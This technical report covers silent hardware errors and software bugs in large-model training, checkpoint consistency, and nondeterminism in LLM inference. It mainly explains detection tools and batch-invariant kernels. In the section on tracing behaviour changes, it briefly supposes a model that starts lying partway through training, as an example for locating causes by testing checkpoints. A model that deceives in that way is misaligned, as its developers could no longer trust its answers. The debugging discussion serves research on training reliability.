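SDCHunter has dealt with 40 incidents at ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected all the confirmed defective GPUs, while the vendor's hardware tests detected 30% and monitoring the loss and the size of the gradient detected 25%. SDCHunter's true detection rate is probably below 100%, because a defective GPU that nobody has found can't be counted as a miss. When the researchers deliberately introduced errors, SDCHunter found 91% of them.

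### Checking the arithmetic during training

SDCHunter starts only after something looks wrong, but hardware errors often have no visible symptoms. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, another ByteDance system, which checks calculations continuously while a model trains. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss.

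One of its methods is a checksum for matrix multiplication. Let **1** be a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each row. For any matrices A and B,

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side adds up the rows of the finished product. The right side adds up the rows of B first and then multiplies by A, which gives the same totals without using the product at all. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

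where a semicolon starts a new row. The correct product is

AB = [19 22; 43 50],

with row totals of 41 and 93. For the other side, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying by A gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, so the two sides agree.

If a faulty chip returns 30 instead of 22, which is a single flipped bit in binary, the first row of the product adds up to 49. The independent calculation still gives 41, so that row contains an error. The same check on columns gives 80 where it should give 72, which places the error in the second column. The check adds little computation for large matrices, because multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications, while the checksum needs only about n² and a similar number of additions. The row check can miss an error if another error in the same row cancels it out.

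The example uses whole numbers that the computer can store exactly, but real training involves rounding. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so storing a result in that range can introduce an error of up to 1. In a row of 4,096 such results, the rounding errors partly cancel, but the total is still typically off by about 37. An alarm set to catch a hardware error of 8 would go off constantly on healthy chips, and an alarm set high enough to avoid these false alarms would miss the hardware error.

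*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that checksums on matrix multiplication raised false alarms on healthy machines when computed in bfloat16. The standard checksum threshold assumes that the number of terms in the sum times the relative rounding error is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, this product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16. The false alarms stopped in 32-bit arithmetic, but the checksums regularly flagged errors on only one of 15 machines known to be faulty. The researchers suggest that the errors may have been too small to detect, may have occurred outside matrix multiplication, or may have become rarer because of the extra work of checking.

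AEGIS reduces the rounding problem by computing its checksums before the GPU rounds the result. When a GPU multiplies bfloat16 matrices, it usually adds up the products in 32-bit precision and rounds only the final result. In tests with artificial errors, checksums computed after rounding were equally reliable only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large.

A mismatch isn't proof of a fault, so AEGIS verifies it later. During training it only compares the totals. If they differ by more than a threshold, which adjusts to recent rounding errors, it saves the few rows or columns needed to repeat the suspicious part of the calculation. The GPU repeats that part when it would otherwise be idle, for example while waiting for another pipeline stage. AEGIS reports SDC only if the new result differs from the old one.

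A second method uses work that training already repeats. To save memory, many systems discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. In a deterministic program the two versions must match bit for bit, so AEGIS compares a fingerprint of each. This comparison detected 12 of the 18 incidents, partly because it covers more kinds of operation and partly because AEGIS ran the checksums, which require more computation, on only a sample of calculations.

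Both methods rely on a GPU giving different answers when it repeats a calculation, so they could miss a chip that made exactly the same mistake both times. Lei and colleagues report that all the faults they observed were intermittent, but AEGIS would find that kind most easily. AEGIS partly compensates for this bias by comparing checksum differences between replicas and warning when one stands out. Eleven of its 21 warnings came from GPUs with reproducible faults.

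In one incident, a single bit of a stored number changed between the forward and backward passes without triggering an error. This challenges the assumption that error-correcting codes make memory safe. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of silent data corruption because these codes protect it. Another GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later.

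### How common the faults are, and how many the tests miss

Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At this rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one detected incident about every eight days.

Other fleets could have very different rates. ByteDance tests its GPUs strictly before using them and removed the faulty ones as AEGIS found them. AEGIS detected 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. If both halves had the same number of GPU-hours, the interval between detected incidents on 10,000 GPUs rose from under six days to nearly 15. Rates also depend on the type of chip, the cooling and the workload. Some errors probably escaped detection, and AEGIS missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't check.

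Ma and colleagues note that Meta attributed six interruptions of its Llama 3 run to SDC, which works out to one for every 3.5 million GPU-hours. ByteDance had one visible failure for every 12 million, so SDC interrupted Meta's run more than three times as often. The comparison is rough, and Meta's count leaves out errors that didn't interrupt the job, which were the great majority at ByteDance.

After giving Meta's and Google's figures for silent data corruption, Zheng and colleagues mention a much larger number, 6,096 "implicit errors" at ByteDance in three months. This is Wan and colleagues' total for all implicit failures, most of which were hangs. Only a few involved invalid numbers, which can also come from bad data or bugs. In one month of large jobs, engineers traced three of four such cases to infrastructure and one to a user's code.

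Estimates of how well standard tests work also seem to conflict. Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic tests, which run artificial workloads, miss over 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues cite earlier work at ByteDance in which the vendor's diagnostics found about 70% of them. But when Lei and colleagues ran such diagnostics on eight machines known to have silent data corruption, the tests flagged only two.

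Lei and colleagues think the difference comes from earlier screening. All eight machines had passed strict stress tests before joining the cluster, so the faults that such tests find easily were already gone. A test that catches 70 of 100 defective chips on arrival may catch few of the remaining 30 when it is run again. Eight machines is a small sample, but the explanation makes sense. An operator that has already screened its hardware should expect the same kind of test to catch much less than 70% of the remaining defective chips.

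### What the errors do to the trained model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption (SDC). They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same deterministic program on both, so that any difference had to come from the fault. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the attention layers' outputs were wrong. Some wrong values were hundreds of times too large, but the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient's size.

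The researchers then trained a model with about eight billion weights on each machine for up to 2,500 steps. The loss curves on faulty and healthy machines were nearly identical, but the weights drifted steadily apart. The rate of drift was similar for most of the faulty machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. This suggests that a small error is enough to put training on a different path, and that ordinary training then widens the gap. One machine matched its healthy partner exactly until about step 450 and then diverged quickly.

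The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on a healthy machine with the training examples in a different order. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines, and usually changed the models' answers no more than reordering the examples did.

One machine, however, produced models that got every question wrong on two of the six sets. On at least one of these, CosmosQA, the loss had spiked near the end of fine-tuning. Two other machines had spikes on the same set in the middle of the run, but their models recovered. A fault that a model can recover from earlier in a run can therefore ruin it if it happens shortly before the end.

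These experiments probably exaggerate the effect on a large job, because each model trained entirely on a faulty machine, while most replicas in a real cluster would be healthy. But the runs were short, and the researchers suggest that longer runs or larger models might show loss spikes in pretraining as well.

Altenbernd and colleagues at TU Berlin trained small models on a single GPU and deliberately flipped bits in the inputs to its matrix-multiplication instructions. Only flipped exponent bits measurably affected the loss. Errors in the backward pass did far more damage than those in the forward pass, because they go straight into the gradient. But the weights changed wherever the researchers introduced errors, even when the loss didn't rise.

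In their main experiment, they trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps. A fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. The table shows the final loss on test data, where lower is better.

| Weights in the model | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspicious steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
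| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. The researchers watched for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeated the step when one occurred, which slowed training by about 1%. However, they switched the faults off during the repeat. A real chip might produce another fault, and all the incidents that AEGIS found were reproducible on the same GPUs, sometimes within seconds. Repeating the step therefore helps, but operators still have to remove the faulty chip.

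The faults in this study also occurred far more often than they do in real clusters. In another test with the smallest model, a fault at every step raised the loss from 4.30 to 7.38, while one fault every thousand steps left it at 4.30.

Watching for large jumps in the loss may miss some of the errors that have lasting effects. Xia and colleagues corrupted different parts of two small models, each with under 140 million weights. Most errors in the forward pass caused a visible jump in the loss that later faded. But errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much each token attends to the others, barely affected the loss at first and led to the largest differences at the end of training. Attention converts its scores into shares that add up to one, so an extreme value makes the model attend to the wrong tokens, and learn from the result, without producing an extreme output.

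These lasting differences may still be small. Xia and colleagues compared them with the variation between fault-free runs, whose final losses differed by less than 0.0005. An effect many times larger than that could still be too small for the TU Berlin experiments to detect.

Artificial errors may also differ from real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulates faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, whereas earlier studies often assumed hypothetical error patterns. It finds that some faults flip several bits at once and that errors can cluster in patterns that follow the GPU's structure. On real hardware, AEGIS caught a defective unit that produced wrong values in groups of four at regular intervals across a matrix, a pattern that random bit flips wouldn't reproduce.

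### Could a model's behaviour change unnoticed?

Measurements by Ma and colleagues showed that SDC can change a model without changing its loss. It can also change a model's answers without lowering its score. On a set of science questions, one faulty machine produced a model with 85.3% accuracy, slightly better than the 84.2% from a healthy machine, yet the two models gave different answers to 21.5% of the questions. Changing the order of the training examples changed only 14.6% of the answers.

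These studies measured loss, weights, gradients and accuracy on multiple-choice questions. None measured behaviour that matters for safety, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests, tells the truth or follows its developer's rules. A model's average loss could stay the same while its behaviour changed in rare situations, because these contribute little to the average.

Any one error probably poses only a modest risk. SDC is undirected, so it seems unlikely to give a model a particular harmful goal. Its effects mostly resembled those of shuffling the training data differently, which developers already accept. If SDC changes the weights during training, the developer will run its safety tests on the changed model, though the tests may not cover the behaviour that changed.

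Corruption late in fine-tuning is more worrying because developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests at this stage, and the run may end before the model can recover. The failures that Ma and colleagues found were obvious because they produced scores of zero, but a test of general knowledge might miss a smaller change to the model's refusals.

Researchers could test whether silent data corruption affects safety training by giving the same training to copies of a model on healthy and faulty machines, repeating it on the healthy machines with several random seeds, and comparing how often each model refuses dangerous requests. If the refusal rates of models trained on faulty machines fell outside the range for those trained on healthy machines, silent data corruption would be a safety problem in its own right. Otherwise, it would be one more source of the variation that safety tests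 already have to deal with.

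## Software errors that leave copies and checkpoints inconsistent

A software bug can make a model's replicas diverge from one another even when every chip works correctly, whereas a corrupted gradient leaves every replica wrong in the same way.

### What has to stay identical

If several machines hold a copy of the same weight, all the copies must be equal after every step. Let θᵢ(t) be machine i's copy of a weight after step t. Then

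θᵢ(t) = θⱼ(t)

for every step t and every two machines i and j that hold that weight. Programmers call a rule that should hold throughout a program's run an invariant.

In basic data parallelism, this invariant covers the whole model. It also covers some weights within a single replica. Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices across GPUs, but engineers often give each GPU a full copy of the small layers, because splitting them would save little memory. The main example is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the model and then applies a learned weight and bias.

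### How BLOOM's copies drifted apart

In 2022, Hugging Face's BigScience project trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. The run took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs and used a newly written optimizer for bfloat16, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. In *Training with Confidence* (2025), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced a bug in that optimizer.

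Because of the bug, the optimizer clipped gradients only on the first GPU in layers that tensor parallelism copies to every GPU instead of splitting. Suppose every GPU in the group holds the same weight θ and gradient g, and clipping multiplies the gradient by c. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the first GPU's copy becomes θ − ηcg and the other copies become θ − ηg, which leaves a gap of η(1 − c)g that later steps don't correct. If the gradient is four times the clipping limit, c is 0.25, and the first GPU changes its copy by only a quarter as much as the others do.

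The all-reduce between replicas didn't correct the mismatch, because it averages each GPU's gradients only with those of its counterparts in other replicas. The first GPUs in all the replicas therefore matched one another, as did the second GPUs, so an engineer who compared whole replicas would have found no difference.

The loss looked normal too, probably because each GPU kept using its own copy and training adjusted the surrounding weights to fit that copy. The damage appears when engineers merge the pieces of the model into a single file, which keeps only one copy of each weight. They do this at the end of training or when they change how the model is split across machines. A developer could therefore test the model on the training cluster and then release a merged version that differs from it.

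BigScience's engineers found the problem after ten days, while investigating another error. One of them wrote a stopgap, *Sync layer norm* (thomasw21, 2022), that averaged the copies whenever the model used them. An early version mistakenly overwrote the stored weights with the sum of all the copies. The permanent fix was apparently a change listed as "Also clip all tp rank parameters" (tp stands for tensor parallel) in the change log for *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, which added the optimizer to Microsoft's DeepSpeed training library.

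To estimate the damage, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model with the same bug. Merging the copies raised validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000. The effect on BLOOM could have been much larger if nobody had noticed the bug for three and a half months, but a short experiment on a small model can't show how much larger.

### How such bugs arise, and why the loss hides them

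Jiang, Zhou and colleagues also collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. Users' own code and the training framework each caused 32% of the errors, while hardware and mathematical routines each caused 12%. The sample contains only errors that someone noticed and explained, so the shares could differ among errors nobody has found.

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 bugs in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM training framework and a companion library. Two of them involve a missing collective operation. In one, each GPU in a tensor-parallel group applies layer normalisation to a different part of a text, and so has only part of the gradient. The GPUs should add these parts together before updating the weights, but the program left out this step. The researchers found this bug in a recent release, three years after BLOOM's engineers had struggled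 with the same kind of layer.

Other bugs scale the gradients wrongly. For example, if eight replicas each divide their gradients by eight before an all-reduce that already takes the mean, the result is one-eighth of the correct value. Every replica then makes the same wrong update, so comparing the replicas does not reveal the error. A wrong parallel layout can also go unnoticed. One bug divided the layers incorrectly between pipeline stages, so the program trained a different model from the one its developers specified.

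Users can cause similar problems in PyTorch, a widely used framework that can wrap a model in code that starts the all-reduce automatically. If a user's program calls the model directly instead of through this wrapper, the replicas never exchange gradients. DeepSpeed's developers have fixed another bug in the optimizer used for BLOOM. The bug left the last portion of each batch out of the average between machines.

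Engineers often miss these errors because the loss averages the effects of millions of operations and fluctuates anyway. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs in which a PyTorch routine occasionally corrupted a few numbers. At the first affected step, the corruption changed the loss, which was above 4, by only 0.00001. Experienced developers spent five days on the problem without finding the cause. Even a visible symptom can go unnoticed. When Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, the loss had not improved for seven days before a developer noticed.

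### Learning the rules from correct runs

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck to test invariants while a model trains. Training software changes too quickly for engineers to write and maintain all the invariants by hand, so TrainCheck infers them from programs that already work, such as a training library's official examples.

It runs these programs on a few GPUs and records which functions they call, a fingerprint of each weight, and details such as the step number and the GPU's position in its parallel group. It then uses a few templates to generate candidate rules from these records. A rule might require two values to be equal, an optimizer update to change the weights, or certain functions to run in a fixed order.

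Many candidate rules hold only in some situations. For example, GPUs in a tensor-parallel group should have equal layer-normalisation weights but different pieces of a split matrix. TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the examples where a candidate holds from those where it fails, and discards the candidate if it finds none. In this case, it finds a label in the code that marks whether a weight is split, and limits the equality rule to unsplit weights. Keeping only the rules that hold most of the time would have missed this one, because equality failed in 38 examples for every one where it held.

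TrainCheck then monitors the actual training job and raises an alarm if a rule fails. In tests on 20 known errors, it detected 18, each within one step of when it first occurred. Methods that look for unusual patterns in the loss, accuracy and gradient size together detected only two. For the BLOOM bug, clipping began at step 2 of the test run and TrainCheck raised the alarm at step 3, using a rule it had learned on two GPUs. It also found six new bugs and usually slowed training by less than 2%.

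TrainCheck's false-alarm rate on correct programs was below 2%, but a faulty program can also trigger alarms unrelated to its bug. In one case, these made up 48 of 100 alarms, although the researchers could dismiss them quickly. TrainCheck can't examine compiled code or routines written in lower-level languages. It also learns rules only for features that its example programs use, and only one of the 15 DeepSpeed examples trained a mixture-of-experts model.

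### Comparing with a single machine

Identical copies can still be wrong, as the scaling bugs show. Jiang, Fu and colleagues therefore built TTrace, which compares a distributed program with a simpler version that runs a small model on one device. TTrace has to distinguish bugs from the slight rounding differences that arise because the two programs add numbers in different orders.

It sets a threshold for each intermediate result by running the single-device program twice on the same data, changing the inputs the second time by about the size of one bfloat16 rounding error. The threshold is based on how much that result changes between the two runs. The researchers' analysis suggests that the error in these results should grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so it should stay manageable even in deep models.

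TTrace then runs one training step in both programs, starting from the same weights and data. The user specifies how the distributed program splits each matrix, and TTrace joins the pieces back together. If GPUs disagree about a part they should share, it reports a conflict. Otherwise it compares each assembled result B with the single-device result A by computing

‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖,

where ‖ ‖ measures the overall size of a matrix, and reports any value above the threshold.

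One error early in the model can make every later layer look wrong. To find the source, TTrace repeats the step but gives each layer the same artificial inputs in both programs. Errors then cannot pass from one layer to the next, so only the faulty layer stands out.

TTrace detected all 11 known bugs and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. In one of the known bugs, the program looked up the wrong numerical representations of words when it used tensor parallelism. An engineer comparing loss curves would have had to wait more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, for the curves to differ by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds.

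Failures in production are harder to find. Zhou and colleagues tried TTrace on 20 cases from ByteDance, only four of which had a single-GPU version. They supplied a multi-GPU reference for the rest, and TTrace flagged 11 of the 20. It missed very small or intermittent errors, partly because it treated them as rounding. Their own tool, OpGuard, located the fault in all 20 by finding the first result that differed by even one bit between two runs. This method requires much tighter control over random numbers and the order of calculations. TTrace is more useful as a quick test before a long run starts, while TrainCheck can catch problems that appear later.

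### What a consistent checkpoint contains

A restarted job can continue as if it had never stopped only if its checkpoint includes everything that affects later steps: the weights, the optimizer's statistics and step counter, the state of every random number generator, and the position in the training data, all from the same step. BLOOM's checkpoints took up 2.3 TB, seven times as much as its bfloat16 weights alone.

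If the data position is out of date, the job repeats or skips examples. An error in the step counter has a less obvious effect. The Adam optimizer keeps a running mean m of each gradient and a running mean v of its square. Both start at zero, so Adam corrects them for the number of steps taken, t. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it changes each weight by

η × [m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)] / √[v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)],

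where β₁ and β₂ are often 0.9 and 0.95. After thousands of steps, both terms in round brackets are practically 1. If a restart restores m and v but resets t to 1, the terms become 0.1 and 0.05, which makes the update 10/√20, or about 2.2, times too large. The factor falls to 1.6 at the next step and is close to 1 within ten. If the learning rate η also depends on t, the disturbance can last far longer.

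Zhou and colleagues describe a ByteDance job that diverged after resuming because the program had overwritten the optimizer's step variable. Engineers needed three days to find the cause by hand.

A checkpoint can also mix pieces from different training steps. Each machine saves its own part of the model, and if one crashes before it finishes saving, its previous piece may remain alongside newer ones from the other machines. Each piece is valid on its own, so the program may load them all without an error. A common precaution is to update a small file that points to the latest complete checkpoint only after every piece has been written.

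Bugs in the saving code can corrupt a checkpoint while the model in memory is still correct. TrainCheck missed one such error in Hugging Face's Transformers library because it was confined to the function that saved the model. A more direct test is to train for some steps past a checkpoint, restart from the checkpoint, repeat those steps, and compare the two results. Zhou and colleagues note that the training software for PaLM, a 2022 Google model, could resume from any checkpoint and match the original run bit for bit, but few other systems have such tight control.

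### Reloading on a different number of machines

After a hardware failure, an operator may want to resume a job on fewer machines. The program then has to reshard the checkpoint, which means joining the pieces of each split matrix in the right order and dividing the matrix again. For weights that several machines hold in full, it must choose one copy or combine them. If the copies differ, either choice changes the model. For example, if four copies of a weight are 1.00, 1.04, 1.04 and 1.04, their average is 1.03, a value that none of the GPUs used. The program should check that the copies match before it merges them.

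A checkpoint also needs to store the total number of examples read by all replicas. Suppose eight replicas have read 1,000 examples each, 8,000 in total, and the job restarts with six. If the checkpoint records only that each replica has read 1,000, the new job may resume at example 6,000 and repeat 2,000 examples. If the job restarts with more machines, the new ones need their own random states. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced an error in which data-loading programs with the same seed all fetched identical data.

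Refusing to load an inconsistent checkpoint is safer than continuing with an unnoticed error, but users may work around the refusal. In Hugging Face's *Problem with bloom-1b7 finetuning*, a user couldn't load a small version of BLOOM because the checkpoint had a different number of files than the program expected. Deleting the file that pointed to the latest checkpoint let training start, but another user explained that the program was now training a new model from scratch.

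### Tracing a change in behaviour to its cause

Suppose a model gives honest answers at step 40,000 of a training run but often lies at step 50,000. The cause could be the data, a change to the code, a hardware error or chance. If the developer kept a checkpoint every 100 steps, they could locate an abrupt change to within 100 steps by testing the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the remaining interval, which would take at most seven tests.

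The developer could then repeat those steps with the earlier code and the same data, and again with the same code and different data. If the lying disappears only with the earlier code, the code change is the likely cause. The developer may need to repeat each run several times to account for chance, and a gradual change is harder to isolate. But without an exact record of which code ran and which examples went into each step, a rerun could change both the code and the data, and the developer couldn't separate their effects.

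A record of code changes isn't enough to diagnose errors like the corrupted numbers in ByteDance's run. The faulty routine had been in PyTorch for seven years, so no recent change would have explained the problem. It also failed only on rare patterns of tokens, so engineers needed data containing those patterns to reproduce it.

Records of the code used in a training run need to identify the exact version. BigScience's notes on the BLOOM run list an unmerged development branch of DeepSpeed and a pre-release version of PyTorch. Developers can keep adding to a branch, so its name alone doesn't show which code ran on a particular day.

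Argonne National Laboratory (2026) advises developers to fix the exact versions of the code and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, along with the list of data files and the proportions of each kind of data. Argonne maintains its own variant of a training library and merged changes from the original 46 times in seven weeks. Any of these merges could have altered the sequence of random numbers. After each one, Argonne runs 50 deterministic steps and accepts the new version only if the loss, gradient size and peak memory use exactly match the previous results. If they don't, engineers search for the change responsible. This test takes little compute and can catch many accidental changes, but it can't reveal an error that both versions share. Fifty steps may also be too few to trigger a rare bug such as ByteDance's, which first affected the loss at step 3,081.

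## Determinism, and why the same input can give different outputs

Argonne's fifty-step test works only if correct software on healthy hardware gives exactly the same numbers every time. This property, determinism, is rare in served models. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token, the same prompt can produce different answers.

### Why the order of addition matters

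Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with only a few significant digits, and they round after every addition. A simple example comes from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰ at the available precision, so rounding removes it. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. The result therefore depends on how the program groups the numbers, even though a + b always equals b + a. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

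A language model's calculations consist largely of long sums. Each entry in a matrix product, for example, is the sum of thousands of smaller products. Kernels, the programs that carry out such operations on a GPU, add the numbers in whatever order is fastest, which varies with the circumstances.

Batch size can change the result by changing the order in which a kernel adds numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds four numbers for each request on a GPU with two processing units. If the batch contains one request, the kernel splits the sum so that both units have work, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four requests, each unit can handle whole sums, and the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Suppose a is 256 and the other three numbers are 1. In bfloat16, which can represent only even numbers in this range, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. The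 split sum is then 256 + 2 = 258 and the sequential sum stays at 256, while the exact answer is 259. Real kernels usually add in 32-bit precision, so the differences are much smaller, but they can still change how the final result rounds.

The order of addition also depends on how many GPUs share a layer. One GPU can add eight products in sequence. If two GPUs share the work through tensor parallelism, each adds four products and an all-reduce combines the subtotals. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that this affects only the layers in which the GPUs split individual sums. In the other layers, each GPU computes complete entries of the result.

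Different types of chip also add numbers in different orders, because software libraries use different kernels for them. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three NVIDIA GPU models. The search produced the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the result for one shape, because several settings were almost equally fast. The GPUs' tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, also round intermediate results differently between generations, and NVIDIA does not document how.

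### Why random timing is rarely the cause in serving

Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives identical bits every time, even though the GPU runs thousands of small tasks, called threads, at once. The timing of threads can randomly change the order in which numbers are added if a kernel uses atomic adds, instructions that let each thread add its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. But Thinking Machines notes that a language model normally uses no atomic adds when it generates text, so thread timing does not normally explain the differences in output that many people blame on it.

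The same input can give different outputs because the number of other users sending requests changes the batch size, which changes the order in which the server adds numbers. The server would repeat its output if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user can control what the others send.

Measurements in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) support this explanation. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU model, software versions, number format and tensor-parallel size stayed the same. Changing the batch size could alter the results, but it made no difference while the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

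Timing matters more in training. A common attention kernel uses atomic adds in the backward pass, and their order can vary between runs. Zheng and colleagues found that scatter-add gave different results on identical inputs until they made it add in a fixed order.

### Four kinds of reproducibility

"Deterministic" can mean several things, and a system that has one of these properties may lack the others.

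| Property | What can change without affecting the result | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | Only the time of the run | Avoid atomic adds and fix the choice of kernels |
| Batch invariance | The other requests in the batch | Add in the same order at every batch size |
| Layout invariance | The number of GPUs that share each layer | Use one order of addition within and between GPUs |
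| Agreement across hardware | The type of chip | Use the same exactly specified arithmetic, in the same order, on every chip |

### How one rounding difference becomes a different answer

Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

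A rounding difference changes a token only when the two most probable candidates are almost tied. The model then continues from a different text, so the answers can quickly diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared a smaller model's answers when each request was processed alone and when it was processed in changing batches. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched for long.

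Such differences can change test scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a reasoning model on the AIME mathematics competition with 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs. The model's accuracy varied by up to 9 percentage points and its answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. The 2024 competition had only 30 questions, so 9 points equals fewer than three questions. A larger test would probably show a smaller swing, but developers publish comparisons based on tests this small.

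### Batch-invariant kernels and what they cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order, no matter how many other requests are in the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size. Attention is harder because the kernel often has to divide a long text among many processing units. If the cache holds 1,000 tokens, an ordinary kernel might split it into four pieces of 250 when the GPU is handling few requests, and into fewer pieces when it is handling many. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so with a size of 256 it always splits the 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

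The drawback is that a batch-invariant kernel can't adapt to the load. Thinking Machines timed a Qwen model with eight billion weights as it generated 1,000 short answers. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary version of vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine, and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced the time to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the ordinary version.

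Later measurements vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another open-source engine. Zhao and colleagues tested much larger models and found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced throughput by up to 74%. Determinism can also slow down requests that don't need it. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

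Better kernels may remove much of this overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, and calls their overhead when generating text "negligible". DeepSeek had to write these kernels itself because NVIDIA's standard matrix library cannot provide batch invariance. *Detent* (2026) uses existing batch-invariant kernels, keeps the state of the batch from affecting which one the engine selects, and reports nearly normal speed.

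Other systems keep the fast kernels and control how the engine uses them. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt separately and then generates text in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It works best for large jobs such as evaluations, because a server with only one active request would use almost all its computation on dummy tokens.

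LLM-42 instead generates text with the ordinary kernels and checks it afterwards. It regularly recomputes the latest tokens in a fixed-size batch, and if a token differs, it goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half the requests never needed this correction, and the engine can skip the check for users who don't need it. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the work further by checking only tokens whose leading candidates were nearly tied.

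The two major open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer batch invariance as an option. vLLM's version is in beta and requires a fairly recent NVIDIA GPU, according to its *Batch Invariance* documentation. The developers have tested it on models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral families. SGLang's version also runs on AMD hardware. At its release in September 2025, it did not support mixture-of-experts models or guarantee identical results with more than two GPUs per layer, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) measured the same dependence on batch size in text-to-image models and found that no comparable fix had been evaluated for them.

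Outputs can be deterministic even at temperatures above zero. The engine then chooses tokens partly at random, but it can generate the random numbers from a seed specific to the request. SGLang adds a seeded random amount to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same prompt and seed then give the same answer, while a new seed can give a different one.

### Matching results across layouts and chips

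Batch-invariant kernels don't make outputs identical when the number of GPUs sharing each layer changes. Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompts with three batch sizes on one, two, four and eight GPUs, 12 combinations in all. A Qwen model with eight billion weights gave 12 different answers per AIME question with ordinary kernels and about eight with batch-invariant ones.

Eight different answers is roughly what we should expect. On one GPU, batch-invariant kernels gave the same answer at all three batch sizes. On two GPUs, they also gave one answer at all three sizes, because adding two subtotals in either order gives the same result, but it differed from the one-GPU answer. With four or eight GPUs, the all-reduce could add the subtotals in different orders, so each batch size could give its own answer. That gives up to 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 different answers across the four GPU counts.

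Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by adding the numbers in a fixed binary tree. For eight subtotals, the order is always

((s₁ + s₂) + (s₃ + s₄)) + ((s₅ + s₆) + (s₇ + s₈)).

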